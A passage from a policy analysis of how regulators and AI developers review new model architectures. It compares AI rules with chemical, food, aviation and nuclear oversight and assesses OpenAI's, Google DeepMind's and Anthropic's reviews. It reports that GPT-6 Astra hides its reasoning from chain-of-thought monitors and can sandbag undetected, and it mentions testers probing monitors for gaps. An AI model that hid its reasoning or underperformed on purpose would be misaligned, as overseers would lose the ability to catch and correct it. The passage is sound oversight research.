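A developer that signs must assess the model's risks and write a safety and security report before putting the model on the EU market. It must give the report to the EU's AI Office by the time of release, but can send the full version up to 15 business days late if it promptly provides an interim version and the AI Office considers that it is acting in good faith. The AI Office may therefore see the full evidence only after customers have started using the model. The release doesn't need the AI Office's approval, although the European Commission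 can later restrict a model or order its withdrawal.

The Code requires the report to include a general description of the model's architecture. It also allows a lighter assessment for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the full process, but only if the developer, among other things, knows of no difference in architecture that could foreseeably increase systemic risk.

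Of these rules, the second provision comes closest to an architecture trigger. A developer that switched to continuous latent reasoning could hardly claim that nobody foresaw a problem, because many researchers have warned of one. A developer that used only two loops could reasonably claim this, since several experts aren't very worried about a design that mild. The developer makes this judgement first, and the AI Office may question it later. Losing the exemption also only requires a fuller assessment, without guaranteeing a fixed amount of time for it.

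The draft Great American AI Act has similar timing. It would require frontier developers to publish a report on each new model "before, or concurrently with," its deployment, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. This deadline still has some value, because the developer has to finish its own assessment by release day and put claims on record that others can check. But it allows the developer to release the model before anyone outside the company has had a chance to find a mistake.

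| Rule | Trigger | Time before release | Examiner | If time runs out or the examiner objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order (voluntary) | Hacking ability above a classified threshold | Up to 30 days | Federal agencies | The developer can release the model either way |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | First release of a covered model, or a substantial modification | 30 days, plus a possible 30 | NSA | The developer can release if the government is late, but must generally follow recommendations made in time |
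| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | General-purpose model with systemic risk | None; report due by release | The developer, which reports to the AI Office | The release goes ahead, but the Commission can act later |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | New frontier model | None; report due by deployment | The developer | The release goes ahead |

### How the United States reviews new chemicals

A much older US law does require a review just because something is new. Under section 5 of the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reviews new chemicals before companies make or import them. The agency keeps an inventory of chemicals already in commerce, and a company must notify it at least 90 days before making or importing any chemical not on the list, whether or not anyone suspects the chemical is dangerous. The EPA can extend the review by up to another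 90 days if it has good reason.

Part of the inventory is confidential because companies want to hide what they are making from competitors. A company that genuinely intends to make a chemical can ask the agency whether that chemical is on the confidential part. A similar process would be useful for AI developers, who could ask about a reference model whose architecture is secret. The executive order already lets them ask whether a model counts as covered.

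The EPA can also decide that a particular use of a listed chemical is a "significant new use". Any company planning that use then has to give 90 days' notice, even though the chemical is old. A regulator could treat a large increase in a model's loops the same way. The law exempts small quantities that a company makes only for research, which would correspond to exempting small experimental models. That exemption should not cover a frontier model that thousands of employees use for ordinary work.

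For the law's first forty years, a company could start production if the EPA had taken no action by the end of the review. The law also didn't require the company to test the chemical first. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2005 that only about 15% of notices included any health or safety test data. The EPA's scientists therefore often judged a new chemical by comparing its structure with those of chemicals they knew more about.

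Even so, by 2005 the EPA had taken some action to reduce the risks of more than 3,500 of the roughly 32,000 new chemicals that companies had submitted, or about one in nine. But comparison with familiar chemicals works least well for the most unusual new ones. An examiner reviewing a new AI architecture would face the same difficulty, since evidence from older models may not apply to it.

In 2016, Congress changed the law so that the EPA must reach a decision on every new chemical before production can begin. If the EPA finds that the chemical is not likely to present an unreasonable risk, the company can go ahead. If it finds that the chemical does present such a risk, the agency must restrict or ban it. The EPA must also impose restrictions if the chemical may present an unreasonable risk, or if there isn't enough information to tell. Under the old rule, a lack of information usually helped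 the company.

The 90-day limit remained in the law, but the EPA has rarely met it. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2023 that the agency had typically completed fewer than 10% of these reviews within 90 days since the 2016 change. If the EPA is late, it generally has to refund the company's fee, but the company must still wait for the decision. Companies can also agree to suspend the clock while they supply more information, and they have a reason to do so if the alternative is a restrictive order. EPA officials said the 2016 law had given them much more work without enough staff to do it.

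These figures cover only delays, so they can't show whether the stricter reviews prevented more harm. They do show that a deadline has little effect when the examiner is understaffed and the only penalty for missing it is a refund.

### When the examiners are late

Under the American AI Security Act, a developer can go ahead if the NSA doesn't finish its review in time. Congress abandoned a similar default for chemicals. If the NSA does finish in time, its recommendations generally bind the developer. The whole process can take no more than 60 days, compared with up to 180 for a chemical before 2016.

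Under release by default, an understaffed agency can't hold up a model for a year, and officials who dislike a company can't stop its product by doing nothing. To stop it, they would have to make a recommendation and be able to defend it. Delays matter more in AI than in chemicals because a frontier model can lose much of its commercial value within months. Chemical companies complain about delays too, but their products usually stay useful for much longer.

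The default works badly for new architectures, though. Examiners will finish quickly with a model that resembles the last one, because they already have the tests. They are most likely to run out of time on a design that needs new methods, which is also the kind they understand least. A developer could make this worse by answering questions slowly, since each day of delay brings release closer. If the rule required a decision before release, the developer would have a reason to answer quickly.

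The EPA's long queues are a weaker argument against required decisions for AI than they seem. The agency receives hundreds of notices a year, while only a few companies build frontier models, and few of those models have a substantially new architecture. A small, well-funded team could keep up with the reviews. But each one would be harder than most chemical reviews, and the government would have to compete with AI companies for qualified reviewers.

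A regulator could also combine the two defaults. A model with a familiar architecture could be deployed when the review period ended, while one above a published depth threshold would wait for a decision. To prevent endless delay, the law could require the examiners to explain any extension in public and let the developer appeal to a court. The judge would need to decide whether the examiners had good reason to want more information. If the judge could uphold an extension only by finding that a catastrophe was imminent, as in the bill that Anthropic has linked to its own proposals, developers would win nearly every appeal.

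A power like the EPA's to allow a chemical under restrictions would be useful here too. If examiners needed more time with a looped model, they could let the developer offer it to a few customers with a fixed limit on loops and no exchange of internal states between agents. The developer would keep logs and give the examiners the results, and could ask them to lift the restrictions once the tests were complete. This would burden the developer less than halting deployment entirely, and the examiners would learn from real use.

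None of these conditions would hold once a developer had published the model's weights. If a missed deadline allowed the release of an open-weight model with an unfamiliar architecture, the release could not be undone, so requiring a decision makes the most sense for these models.

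## Why a developer's own review may stop too early

Under the US and EU rules now in force, a developer can decide for itself how long to study a new model before releasing it. It has reason to look for dangerous defects, since an accident could drive away customers and bring lawsuits. But each day of waiting costs it money, and other people would suffer much of the harm from a defect it missed.

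### A calculation of when to stop

A small calculation shows how far this can shorten a review. The figures are purely illustrative.

Suppose there is a probability p that a new model has a serious hidden defect, which would cause harm H if the developer released the model without finding it. Each day of delay costs c. If the defect exists, the chance that examiners find it within t days is 1 − exp(−t/T), where T measures how slow the search is. With T at 20 days, they have a 50% chance of finding it after about 14 days and a 63% chance after 20. The expected total cost of a review that lasts t days is

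ct + pH · exp(−t/T)

Waiting costs ct, and the rest is the expected harm from a defect that the examiners miss. Another day of review is worthwhile as long as it reduces the expected harm by more than c. The reduction is pH/T a day at the start and shrinks as the search goes on. It falls to c, and the review should end, at

t = T ln(pH/(cT))

where ln is the natural logarithm. If pH is less than cT, even the start of a review costs more than it is worth, and the best length is zero.

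Suppose pH is $200 million (for example, a 1% chance of $20 billion in harm), delay costs $2 million a day, and T is 20 days. At the start, review reduces the expected harm by $10 million a day, five times the cost of the delay, and it remains worthwhile for about 32 days.

A developer that expects to bear a quarter of the harm counts only $50 million of it. For this developer, review is worth $2.5 million a day at the start, while delay costs $2 million a day, so it stops after about 4.5 days. If a rival launches a competing model and the daily cost of delay doubles to $4 million, the developer does not review at all.

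| Who decides | Expected harm counted | Cost per day | Length of review | Chance of finding the defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone who counts all the harm | $200 million | $2 million | 32 days | 80% |
| A developer that bears a quarter of it | $50 million | $2 million | 4.5 days | 20% |
| The same developer after a rival's launch | $50 million | $4 million | 0 days | 0% |

The developer saves about $25 million by stopping at 4.5 days rather than 32, but exposes everyone else to about $90 million more in expected harm. Even a careful, honest developer could make this choice by correctly counting only its own costs.

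The rival's launch is also less of a reason to hurry than it looks to the developer. Customers who switch to the rival still get a model, so much of what the developer loses is not a loss to the public. Even if the whole $4 million were, the best review would last about 18 days. (That 32 days is close to the 30-day windows in US proposals is a coincidence of the figures chosen here.)

A new architecture widens the gap in one respect, because examiners who need new methods will search more slowly, which raises T. If T rises from 20 days to 25, the review length that is best for everyone increases slightly, to about 35 days. But the developer that bears a quarter of the harm stops reviewing, because the first day of review is now worth only $2 million to it, the same as a day's delay costs. An unfamiliar design may also be more likely to have a defect, and a higher p would push the developer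 back towards reviewing, but a developer acting in its own interest may still skip the review because the model is hard to examine.

### What the calculation leaves out

Reputation and legal liability both increase the share of the harm that a developer bears. If courts made the developer pay for all the damage and it had the money, it would choose a 32-day review without being required to. But a company can't pay more than it is worth, and the harms that worry people most are larger than that. Victims would also have to trace the damage to the model, which is harder when the model's reasoning was never written down.

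Some defects could hurt the developer more than they hurt the public. A model that says something offensive may do little harm but badly embarrass its developer, so the developer may test for this longer than the public interest requires. Developers probably underinvest most in looking for harms that are spread over many people or are hard to connect to one company.

The developer also has to estimate p, the chance of a defect, and the people who estimate it have often spent months building the model. If their estimate is half the true value, a developer that bore all the harm would stop its review after 18 days, and one that bore a quarter of the harm would not start a review.

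A review prevents harm only if someone acts on its findings, but the calculation assumes that finding a defect prevents the harm at no further cost. If the developer fixes only half the defects its examiners find, each day of review is worth half as much, and the best length for everyone falls from 32 days to 18. So a longer review period is a poor remedy for a company that ignores its examiners, and it would be better to change who makes the decision at the end.

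Delay can also hurt people other than the developer, for instance if a new model would have helped defend computer systems. A developer that ignored those people would review for too long. And no amount of testing would reveal some defects, such as a decline in monitorability that shows only over several generations of models. The formula is therefore no basis for a legal deadline.

### When rivals face the same choice

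The calculation treats a rival's launch as a chance event, but the rival is making the same calculation. If each developer expects the other to release early, both have a reason to skip the review, even if both would prefer that everyone waited. Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Renan Araujo of IAPS describe the choice of architecture as the same kind of coordination problem.

An agreement among developers to review before launching can end a race between them, but they need some other reason to protect everyone else. In the example, the agreement would bring the daily cost back down to $2 million, and the developer would again choose 4.5 days rather than zero. It would have no reason of its own to review for 32 days, because three-quarters of the harm would still fall on people outside the agreement.

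Delaney and colleagues argue that how strong the arrangement must be depends on how large the monitorability tax is compared with what society gains from monitorability. If the tax is close to zero, a norm may be enough. IAPS wants developers to publish monitorability results in their system cards. The Frontier Model Forum similarly recommends standard evaluations, with results in model cards where appropriate. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* argues that publication gives developers a reputational reason to preserve monitorability and makes coordination easier. It recommends disclosing five indicators, including architectural details and how well a monitor detects misbehaviour, and finds that each has already been disclosed by at least one leading developer.

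If the tax were somewhat higher, a developer would lose business by accepting it alone but might accept it if its main rivals did too. A voluntary agreement could then work, provided the companies could check on each other. If the tax rose further, each company would gain so much by cheating that only a domestic law would make them comply. If avoiding the tax let foreign developers overtake those bound by the law, governments would need an international agreement.

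Some people think the United States is already in that last position. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, argued in September 2026 that the country could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", as Axios reported in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. His argument has some force against permanently giving up a much cheaper architecture, but much less against a one-month review, after which the developer may well release the model anyway.

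However, a developer could lose more from a review than days of delay. If the examiners conclude that the design is too hard to monitor, the developer must bear the monitorability tax for as long as it goes without that design. A company that expects this conclusion may therefore prefer not to review the design.

Nobody knows how large the monitorability tax is. OpenAI needed extra computation to run smaller, more monitorable models, which is one form of the tax. For looping, the tax seems to be mostly memory. No public result shows how much a frontier developer would give up by rejecting continuous latent reasoning. It could be nothing, or so much that no agreement would survive.

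A failed agreement might be worse than none. If developers held back from new designs for several years and then all abandoned the agreement at once, they would apply far more computing power to those designs than they have today, and capabilities could jump. IAPS recommends that governments prepare ways to verify compliance however large the tax turns out to be, and that researchers learn to monitor the next generation of architectures in case efforts to preserve current ones fail.

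### The chemical industry's promise

All this is theory, and companies sometimes behave better than theory predicts. The chemical industry provides unusually good evidence of how companies actually behave, because US plants have to report their toxic emissions to the government.

After an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the public turned against the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. The industry's main US trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to join. Jennifer Nash observes in a National Academies volume that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy.

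The programme listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Each company chose its own targets and assessed its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check the assessment. A member of the association's board called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had not expelled any company for doing badly.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, improved its members' environmental performance. They followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with those expected for its size and line of business. Companies with dirtier plants were more likely to be members, and King and Lenox found no evidence that members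 improved faster than other companies.

In the researchers' simpler models, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for lasting differences between companies, but this stricter test relied only on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. Members might also have reported their emissions more carefully at first, which would have made them look dirtier than they were. Toxicity-weighted emissions across the whole industry fell by nearly half over the period, so anyone who looked only at members would have seen pollution falling and might have credited the programme.

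A later study of 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001, *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013), reached a harsher conclusion. It estimated that taking part in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside it. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so this amounts to roughly four years of lost progress. Because dirtier companies tended to join, the study used facts that help predict whether a company would take part but should not directly affect how much a given plant pollutes, such as membership of the association before the programme existed.

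King and Lenox suggest that a poor performer may join a safety programme for protection and then put in less effort, because membership reassures customers, neighbours and regulators who can't tell good companies from bad ones. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self regulation of environmental externalities*, adds that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, which tempts each company to let the others do the work. An AI developer could get similar protection by announcing that it reviews every new architecture, if outsiders can't tell a thorough review from a token one.

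The same two economists who found more pollution also found fewer accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) covers 2,963 plants over the same years and estimates that taking part reduced accidents by 2.99 per 100 plants a year, or 69.3%. Their alternative method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66 per 100 plants. Both estimates show a reduction, but its size is uncertain.

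The difference between pollution and accidents makes sense if companies respond to the share of harm they bear. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while emissions mostly harm other people. Neither study tested that explanation. If it is right, a developer's own review should be more reliable at catching defects that would hurt the developer, such as a tendency to sabotage the developer's code, than defects that would mainly hurt outsiders.

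### Whether outside auditors helped

In 2005, after the early criticism, Responsible Care began requiring every member to have independent auditors certify its management systems. Researchers could then compare members with non-members before and after the change.

*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) examined third-party certification using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) likewise found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 plants.

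According to an early draft of the emissions study, Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado's *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2013), the auditors checked whether a company had a system for setting and pursuing environmental goals, but the standard did not limit how much the company could emit. The programme also had less to add over time, because by 2002 government rules covered 75% of its original activities, up from 13% in 1988.

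Andrew King, one of the programme's early critics, is more positive. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he wrote that the reforms seemed to have helped, citing an article he and two colleagues published in 2005. Certification began only that year, so the article could hardly have measured its effect. The before-and-after studies are better evidence of whether certification worked.

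Outside audits are sometimes associated with better results. The 2013 draft cites two careful studies of ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management, in which certified plants reduced their pollution more than others did. But an auditor can confirm that a developer held its review and kept good records of it without confirming that anyone can monitor the model.

### Food ingredients that companies declare safe

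US food law is closer to an AI developer's self-review, because a company can judge the safety of its own product. Since 1958, a company has needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a new food additive, unless qualified experts generally recognise the substance as safe. Congress had familiar ingredients such as vinegar and flour in mind, but a company can decide for itself whether a substance qualifies, and it doesn't have to tell the FDA.

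The Pew Charitable Trusts (2013) estimated that companies had used about 1,000 chemicals on this basis without notifying the FDA. Some companies did notify the agency voluntarily, submitting more than 1,200 notices by March 2025, according to Holland & Knight's *From Voluntary To Mandatory* (2026).

*Pew Study Details Conflicts of Interest in Food Additives Safety Reviews* (2013) reports financial conflicts of interest throughout 451 safety determinations from 1997 to 2012. The people who made them were company employees, paid consultants, or experts chosen by the company or its consultants. A decade later, *Out of balance* (Matouskova, Neltner and Maffini, 2023) found that the conflicts persisted.

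Most of these substances may well be safe, and a conflict of interest doesn't prove that any of them is harmful, but nobody outside the companies can say how many are unsafe. Researchers could check what Responsible Care achieved because chemical plants had to report their emissions, but no such record exists for an ingredient the FDA has never heard of.

In August 2026, the FDA proposed to make notification compulsory, partly because it found the analyses behind some of the companies' conclusions inadequate. According to The National Law Review's *No More GRAS Self-Affirmations?* (2026), the agency had long held that compulsory notices would take too many resources to administer. It is taking comments on the proposal until 9 December.

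Under the FDA's proposed rule, a company would still judge an ingredient's safety itself and could sell it while the agency read the notice. The FDA would have 45 days to decide whether a notice was complete enough to review, according to The National Law Review's *FDA's Proposed GRAS Rule* (2026), but the company would not have to wait for that decision. Similar notification would still be an improvement for AI architectures, because an outsider who doesn't know that a developer has changed its design can't ask whether anyone reviewed it.

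### Delegated approval of the Boeing 737 MAX

Aircraft makers face much stricter rules, but their regulator delegates part of its work to them. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorises some Boeing employees to approve parts of an aircraft's design on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft better than the agency's staff do, but Boeing pays their salaries.

The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the plane's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. During development, Boeing gave MCAS more power and allowed it to act at lower speeds, but some FAA officials who needed to know about these changes were unaware of them. Faulty readings from a single sensor activated MCAS on each of two flights that crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

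In a September 2020 report, the Democratic majority on the House Transportation Committee blamed the 737 MAX crashes partly on commercial pressure from a competing Airbus model. It also found cases where Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA had not passed on important information. Boeing wanted airlines to be able to move pilots over from the previous 737 without simulator training, which gave it a reason to present the MCAS flight-control software as a minor addition.

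One disaster can't show how often delegation fails, and the FAA has relied on delegation for many aircraft that proved safe. But this disaster is relevant to looped models because Boeing changed a feature after officials had formed a view of it, much as a developer could raise the number of loops after a review. Boeing wanted the change and was also best placed to judge whether it mattered.

### Where self-regulation has worked

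The best case for self-regulation comes from nuclear power. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the companies that run US reactors set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. King and Lenox report that Joseph Rees, who studied INPO in detail, concluded that it was highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents. His case study had no comparison group, so it is weaker evidence than the statistics on Responsible Care, but reactor accidents are too rare for statistics of that kind.

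Unlike the chemical association, INPO was backed by a regulator that could shut a reactor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". INPO had twice shown the NRC its assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the NRC then ordered a shutdown. An operator that ignored its peers could therefore lose its plant's income.

King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders". A trade association is badly placed to impose penalties, partly because competition law often limits what rivals may do to one another. The same law could restrict an agreement among AI developers to punish a member that released a model too soon. Besides regulators, King and Lenox mention independent certifiers, campaign groups and the press as possible outsiders. But each would need to know what the developer had built, and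 the architectures of most leading models are secret.

Nuclear operators also had less reason to cheat, because regulation limited competition, and a plant that closed for repairs did not lose its customers for good. Like nuclear operators, frontier AI developers are few, which makes it easier to notice who isn't cooperating, but they compete far more intensely.

Self-regulation can work without a regulator if the members suffer from the damage. King describes fishermen at Port Lincoln, in Australia, who cut their own catches of tuna and lobster. The stocks recovered and the fishermen made more money, because they would later live on the fish they left in the water. They bore nearly all of the harm from overfishing. Chemical companies, by contrast, were protecting their shared reputation, which King and Lenox point out is different from clean air. A company can defend its reputation by improving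 its public relations.

AI developers share a reputation too, and a bad enough accident at one company could bring strict rules for all of them. The largest developers therefore have a reason to want careful reviews across the industry, but unless outsiders can measure the results, they have nearly as strong a reason to want reviews that only look careful. In an architecture review, examiners can measure monitorability. A promise to spend 30 days on a review resembles the practices in Responsible Care, which companies could adopt without polluting any less. A developer could instead commit to a result by promising that monitors will catch as much misbehaviour as they did with its previous model. An outsider with access to the model could then check whether the developer had kept that promise.

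## How established AI developers have reviewed their own changes

Outsiders can judge a developer's self-review by asking five questions. Did the developer finish it before deployment, while it could still change its plans? Did it publish the results, including the bad ones? Could anyone outside the company check them? Did the developer say beforehand what result would stop the deployment? A company that sets its limit afterwards can set it just beyond what the reviewers found. And if the result was bad, did the developer accept a significant setback, such as a delayed or cancelled release?

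Self-review should be most likely to work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which have more money and staff for it than almost any other developer. They also know what is at stake. Researchers from all three, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote Korbak et al. (2025), which described written reasoning as a fragile opportunity for safety.

### The report about Astra

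On 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Amir Efrati reported in The Information that the model used recurrent depth, citing a person with knowledge of its development. In passages quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, he wrote that the technique improved Astra's performance but would make it and similar models reveal less of their thinking. He added that this wasn't necessarily a significant problem in Astra itself. People inside OpenAI and elsewhere were worried about what would happen if developers took the technique further.

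OpenAI published a post about Astra the same day. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* noted that the post promised additional chain-of-thought monitoring.

Before Pachocki replied, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who now runs the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be "violating one of the few redlines" in the AI industry.

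No company had formally agreed to such a limit. The 2025 paper on monitorability cited the research that Astra's technique reportedly resembles, but it did not recommend that developers rule out such designs. So OpenAI may have broken an expectation, but not a written promise. Adler's complaint still has merit, because the industry had few other shared expectations about how to build models.

Pachocki responded about four hours after the story appeared. He said he wanted to prevent "confused reporting" from setting off a race into AI models that can't be monitored. He also said the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Kahn reports that Pachocki and several colleagues also said OpenAI had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Pachocki promised more details of the architecture later.

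The essay *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains why the figure for depth might be reassuring. It treats looping as just another way to add layers. Using invented figures, it supposes that GPT-4 has 120 layers and Astra has 180, and suggests that nobody would have complained if OpenAI had added the extra 60 in the usual way. OpenAI did go from 48 layers in GPT-2 to 96 in GPT-3 without an outcry, but no developer was relying on written reasoning to catch sabotage at the time.

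Pachocki's statement persuaded some critics. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, who had called the news very bad if true, called the clarification great news. He still thought it very important that companies go no further until they have much better tools for aligning models and reading their internal states.

Peter Wildeford, policy director at the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, told Kahn that OpenAI's use of recurrent depth was "potentially reckless". He cited the Hugging Face investigation, which had depended on the agents' written reasoning. Like Adler, he worded his criticism conditionally, saying that if OpenAI was moving away from readable reasoning, it was going in the wrong direction.

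On 3 September, OpenAI released Astra and acknowledged in its safety overview that the model was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reported that Astra could control its chain of thought better than its predecessor and was less likely to write anything incriminating there. When testers told it to underperform on purpose, it could do so undetected. The overview doesn't mention the model's architecture.

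### What is known about the model and about its design

OpenAI has published good evidence that Astra is harder to monitor. The evidence about its architecture is much weaker, and even whether it is looped is disputed. Kahn treats the looping as established. Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* says OpenAI disputes The Information's reporting. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, which covers disclosures up to mid-October, says OpenAI has not categorically confirmed that Astra is looped.

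These accounts may be compatible, since OpenAI could be using some looping and disputing only the suggestion that it hides Astra's thinking. According to Axios, the company says that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models but that nobody intended this. OpenAI could clear up the confusion by publishing the number of loops.

Even if Astra is looped, no public evidence shows that looping made it harder to monitor. Tomek Korbak, who has been looking for the cause at OpenAI, found that Astra's control over its chain of thought increased during reinforcement learning, which suggests that training is the cause. He also found that, over several generations of models, this control has risen along with what the models can do without writing out their reasoning. That finding is harder to interpret, because the extra depth from looping could also help a model do more without writing.

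OpenAI had reported in March that reinforcement learning made models less able to control their reasoning, but *Astra is hard to monitor* also notes that it made Astra more able to do so. Something else had presumably changed. Looping may be the cause, but OpenAI might also have changed the training data or accidentally put pressure on the chain of thought.

Other companies' accounts of their models offer some support for OpenAI's explanation. Google DeepMind describes the monitorability of Gemini 4 Argon, its newest frontier model, as "more challenging compared to past models". Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its Mythos-class models. Outsiders can't check those models' architectures either, but if they are conventional, monitorability is falling for reasons other than looping.

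OpenAI could test its explanation by training two smaller models that differ only in whether they loop and comparing how easy they are to monitor. It previously trained a family of models of different sizes to see how size affected monitorability. No such comparison for looping is public.

OpenAI has disclosed little about the design since the release. In his essay of 6 September, Pachocki gave three reasons for the decline in monitorability, none of them architectural, and did not provide the details he had promised. Outsiders still don't know how many loops Astra runs, whether OpenAI could add more without retraining the model, or how the company measured depth. OpenAI also decided not to give the public a mode in which Astra answers without reasoning, which makes it harder for independent researchers to measure what the model can do without visible reasoning.

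### How OpenAI's review of Astra measures up

OpenAI tested Astra's monitorability before releasing it to customers. It also says it now runs an alignment evaluation that can block a model like Astra from internal use. It has not said whether low monitorability alone would block a model, or whether anyone reviewed the decision to use looping before the main training run.

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing results that made its new flagship look worse. Its system card reports a "substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* highlighted another finding, that for most output lengths monitorability was significantly lower than for GPT-5.6 Sol even when the monitor could see both the model's reasoning and its actions.

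Korbak has said that monitors with access to both still work reliably. He could be right, because a monitor can catch fewer cases than before and still catch enough. But OpenAI had not said in advance how many would be enough.

Outsiders could check some of this. The UK AI Security Institute ran some of its own monitorability tests on Astra. The evaluator METR later tried to get past OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents, and *Transparency Disclosures* cites that work as an example of testers finding weaknesses in the monitors' coverage. OpenAI allowed METR to test its monitors but has published nothing that would let outsiders verify Astra's design.

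OpenAI did badly on naming a limit. In the system card, it commits that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations, but it does not specify the limit. OpenAI published this commitment with Astra, so it could not have prevented Astra's release. By ruling out only "further" degradation, OpenAI also accepts the decline that has already happened. Korbak says the company believes some level of monitorability is required and will explain its thinking soon.

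OpenAI released Astra despite the bad result. It now monitors all external use in which Astra operates tools, which it says takes significant computing power. That is a real sacrifice, but it compensates for a weakness in the model and did not require OpenAI to hold the model back.

By limiting the number of loops, OpenAI may also have sacrificed performance to keep Astra's reasoning readable. But *The Specter Of Neuralese* suggests that a company that cared only about performance might still settle on a few loops, because each extra loop takes computing power that could be used for more written reasoning. Without OpenAI's figures, outsiders can't tell how much of the limit was due to restraint and how much to ordinary engineering.

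OpenAI defends the release partly by arguing that Astra behaves better. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that important parts of the evidence for Astra's good behaviour come from monitoring its chain of thought, which now reveals less. Astra could therefore have received fewer flags because it misbehaved less or because the monitors saw less of its misbehaviour. The objection is weaker for evidence about Astra's actions, because monitors that read only actions reportedly worked better on Astra than on earlier models.

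Better behaviour might well justify releasing a model that is harder to monitor. OpenAI's case would be more convincing if it had said before the tests how much behaviour had to improve to make up for a given loss of monitorability.

### How Google DeepMind and Anthropic compare

Google DeepMind published its audit of DiffusionGemma after releasing the model. Some of the testing may have taken place before the release, since the team that built the model took part, but there is no public evidence that the release depended on the results. The auditors compared DiffusionGemma with Gemma 4 and set no pass mark.

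Outsiders can easily check the audit, because anyone can download both models and repeat the experiments or run new ones, as Asaria and colleagues did. The result was good, so Google has not yet had to choose between this architecture and monitorability. That choice would also have been fairly easy, because DiffusionGemma is not the company's main product.

Gemini 4 Argon is closer to a real test of Google's discipline. Google reported that the model was harder to monitor, but that its chain of thought was still legible and informative. After adjusting for the length of the reasoning, Google found that Argon had no more control over its chain of thought than Gemini 3.1 Pro did. Google also published how much misbehaviour its monitors caught from actions alone, from reasoning alone and from both. These disclosures are useful. The decline in monitorability seems milder than Astra's, though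 the two companies' tests differ too much for a proper comparison. Google says it may show outside evaluators the raw reasoning when that is proportionate to a specific purpose, which leaves the decision with Google.

Anthropic has not published a review of an architectural change, and outsiders don't know whether it has made such a change. The nearest equivalent is its 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic finished the review before general internal use of the model began, and later published an account that included what the review missed. But all the reviewers worked for Anthropic, and the company has not said what finding would have kept the model from general internal use.

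*Astra is hard to monitor* notes that Anthropic disclosed at least one relevant mistake in its own risk report, which says the company accidentally put training pressure on its models' chains of thought. Such an error can make a model's written reasoning less trustworthy even if its architecture hasn't changed, and outsiders would probably not have learned of this one if Anthropic hadn't disclosed it. METR has since reviewed part of the company's August risk report.

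Anthropic is more cautious about sharing its designs. In October it said it would "generally seek" to share information about architectures with outside evaluators when that information was highly relevant to a risk assessment. It also warned of a high risk of accidental leaks. That concern is reasonable, since a rival could copy a good design, but Anthropic would itself judge what is relevant.

| Question | OpenAI (GPT-6 Astra) | Google DeepMind (DiffusionGemma) | Anthropic (Claude Mythos Preview) |
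|---|---|---|---|
| Finished before deployment? | Monitorability tests, yes; review of the design, unknown | Published after release | Yes, before general internal use |
| Published? | Test results, but not the design | Yes | Yes, afterwards |
| Open to outside checks? | Partly | Yes | No |
| Stopping result named beforehand? | No | No | No |
| Real cost after a bad result? | Paid for more monitoring, but released the model | No bad result | No bad result during the review |

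The three columns describe different kinds of review, so the table can't be used to rank the companies. Only the Google audit was openly about a new architecture, while Anthropic's review was about capability. None of the companies said in advance what result would have stopped it from going ahead.

*Transparency Disclosures* compares the companies more evenly, auditing each against the same five indicators. All three fully disclosed how much a monitor gains from reading the chain of thought, but made only partial disclosures about the other four indicators: outside access to the reasoning and the architecture, legibility, faithfulness, and how much misbehaviour the monitors catch.

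### What the companies say about opaque recurrence

None of the three companies has published a rule against opaque recurrence, meaning loops that pass unreadable states from one step to the next.

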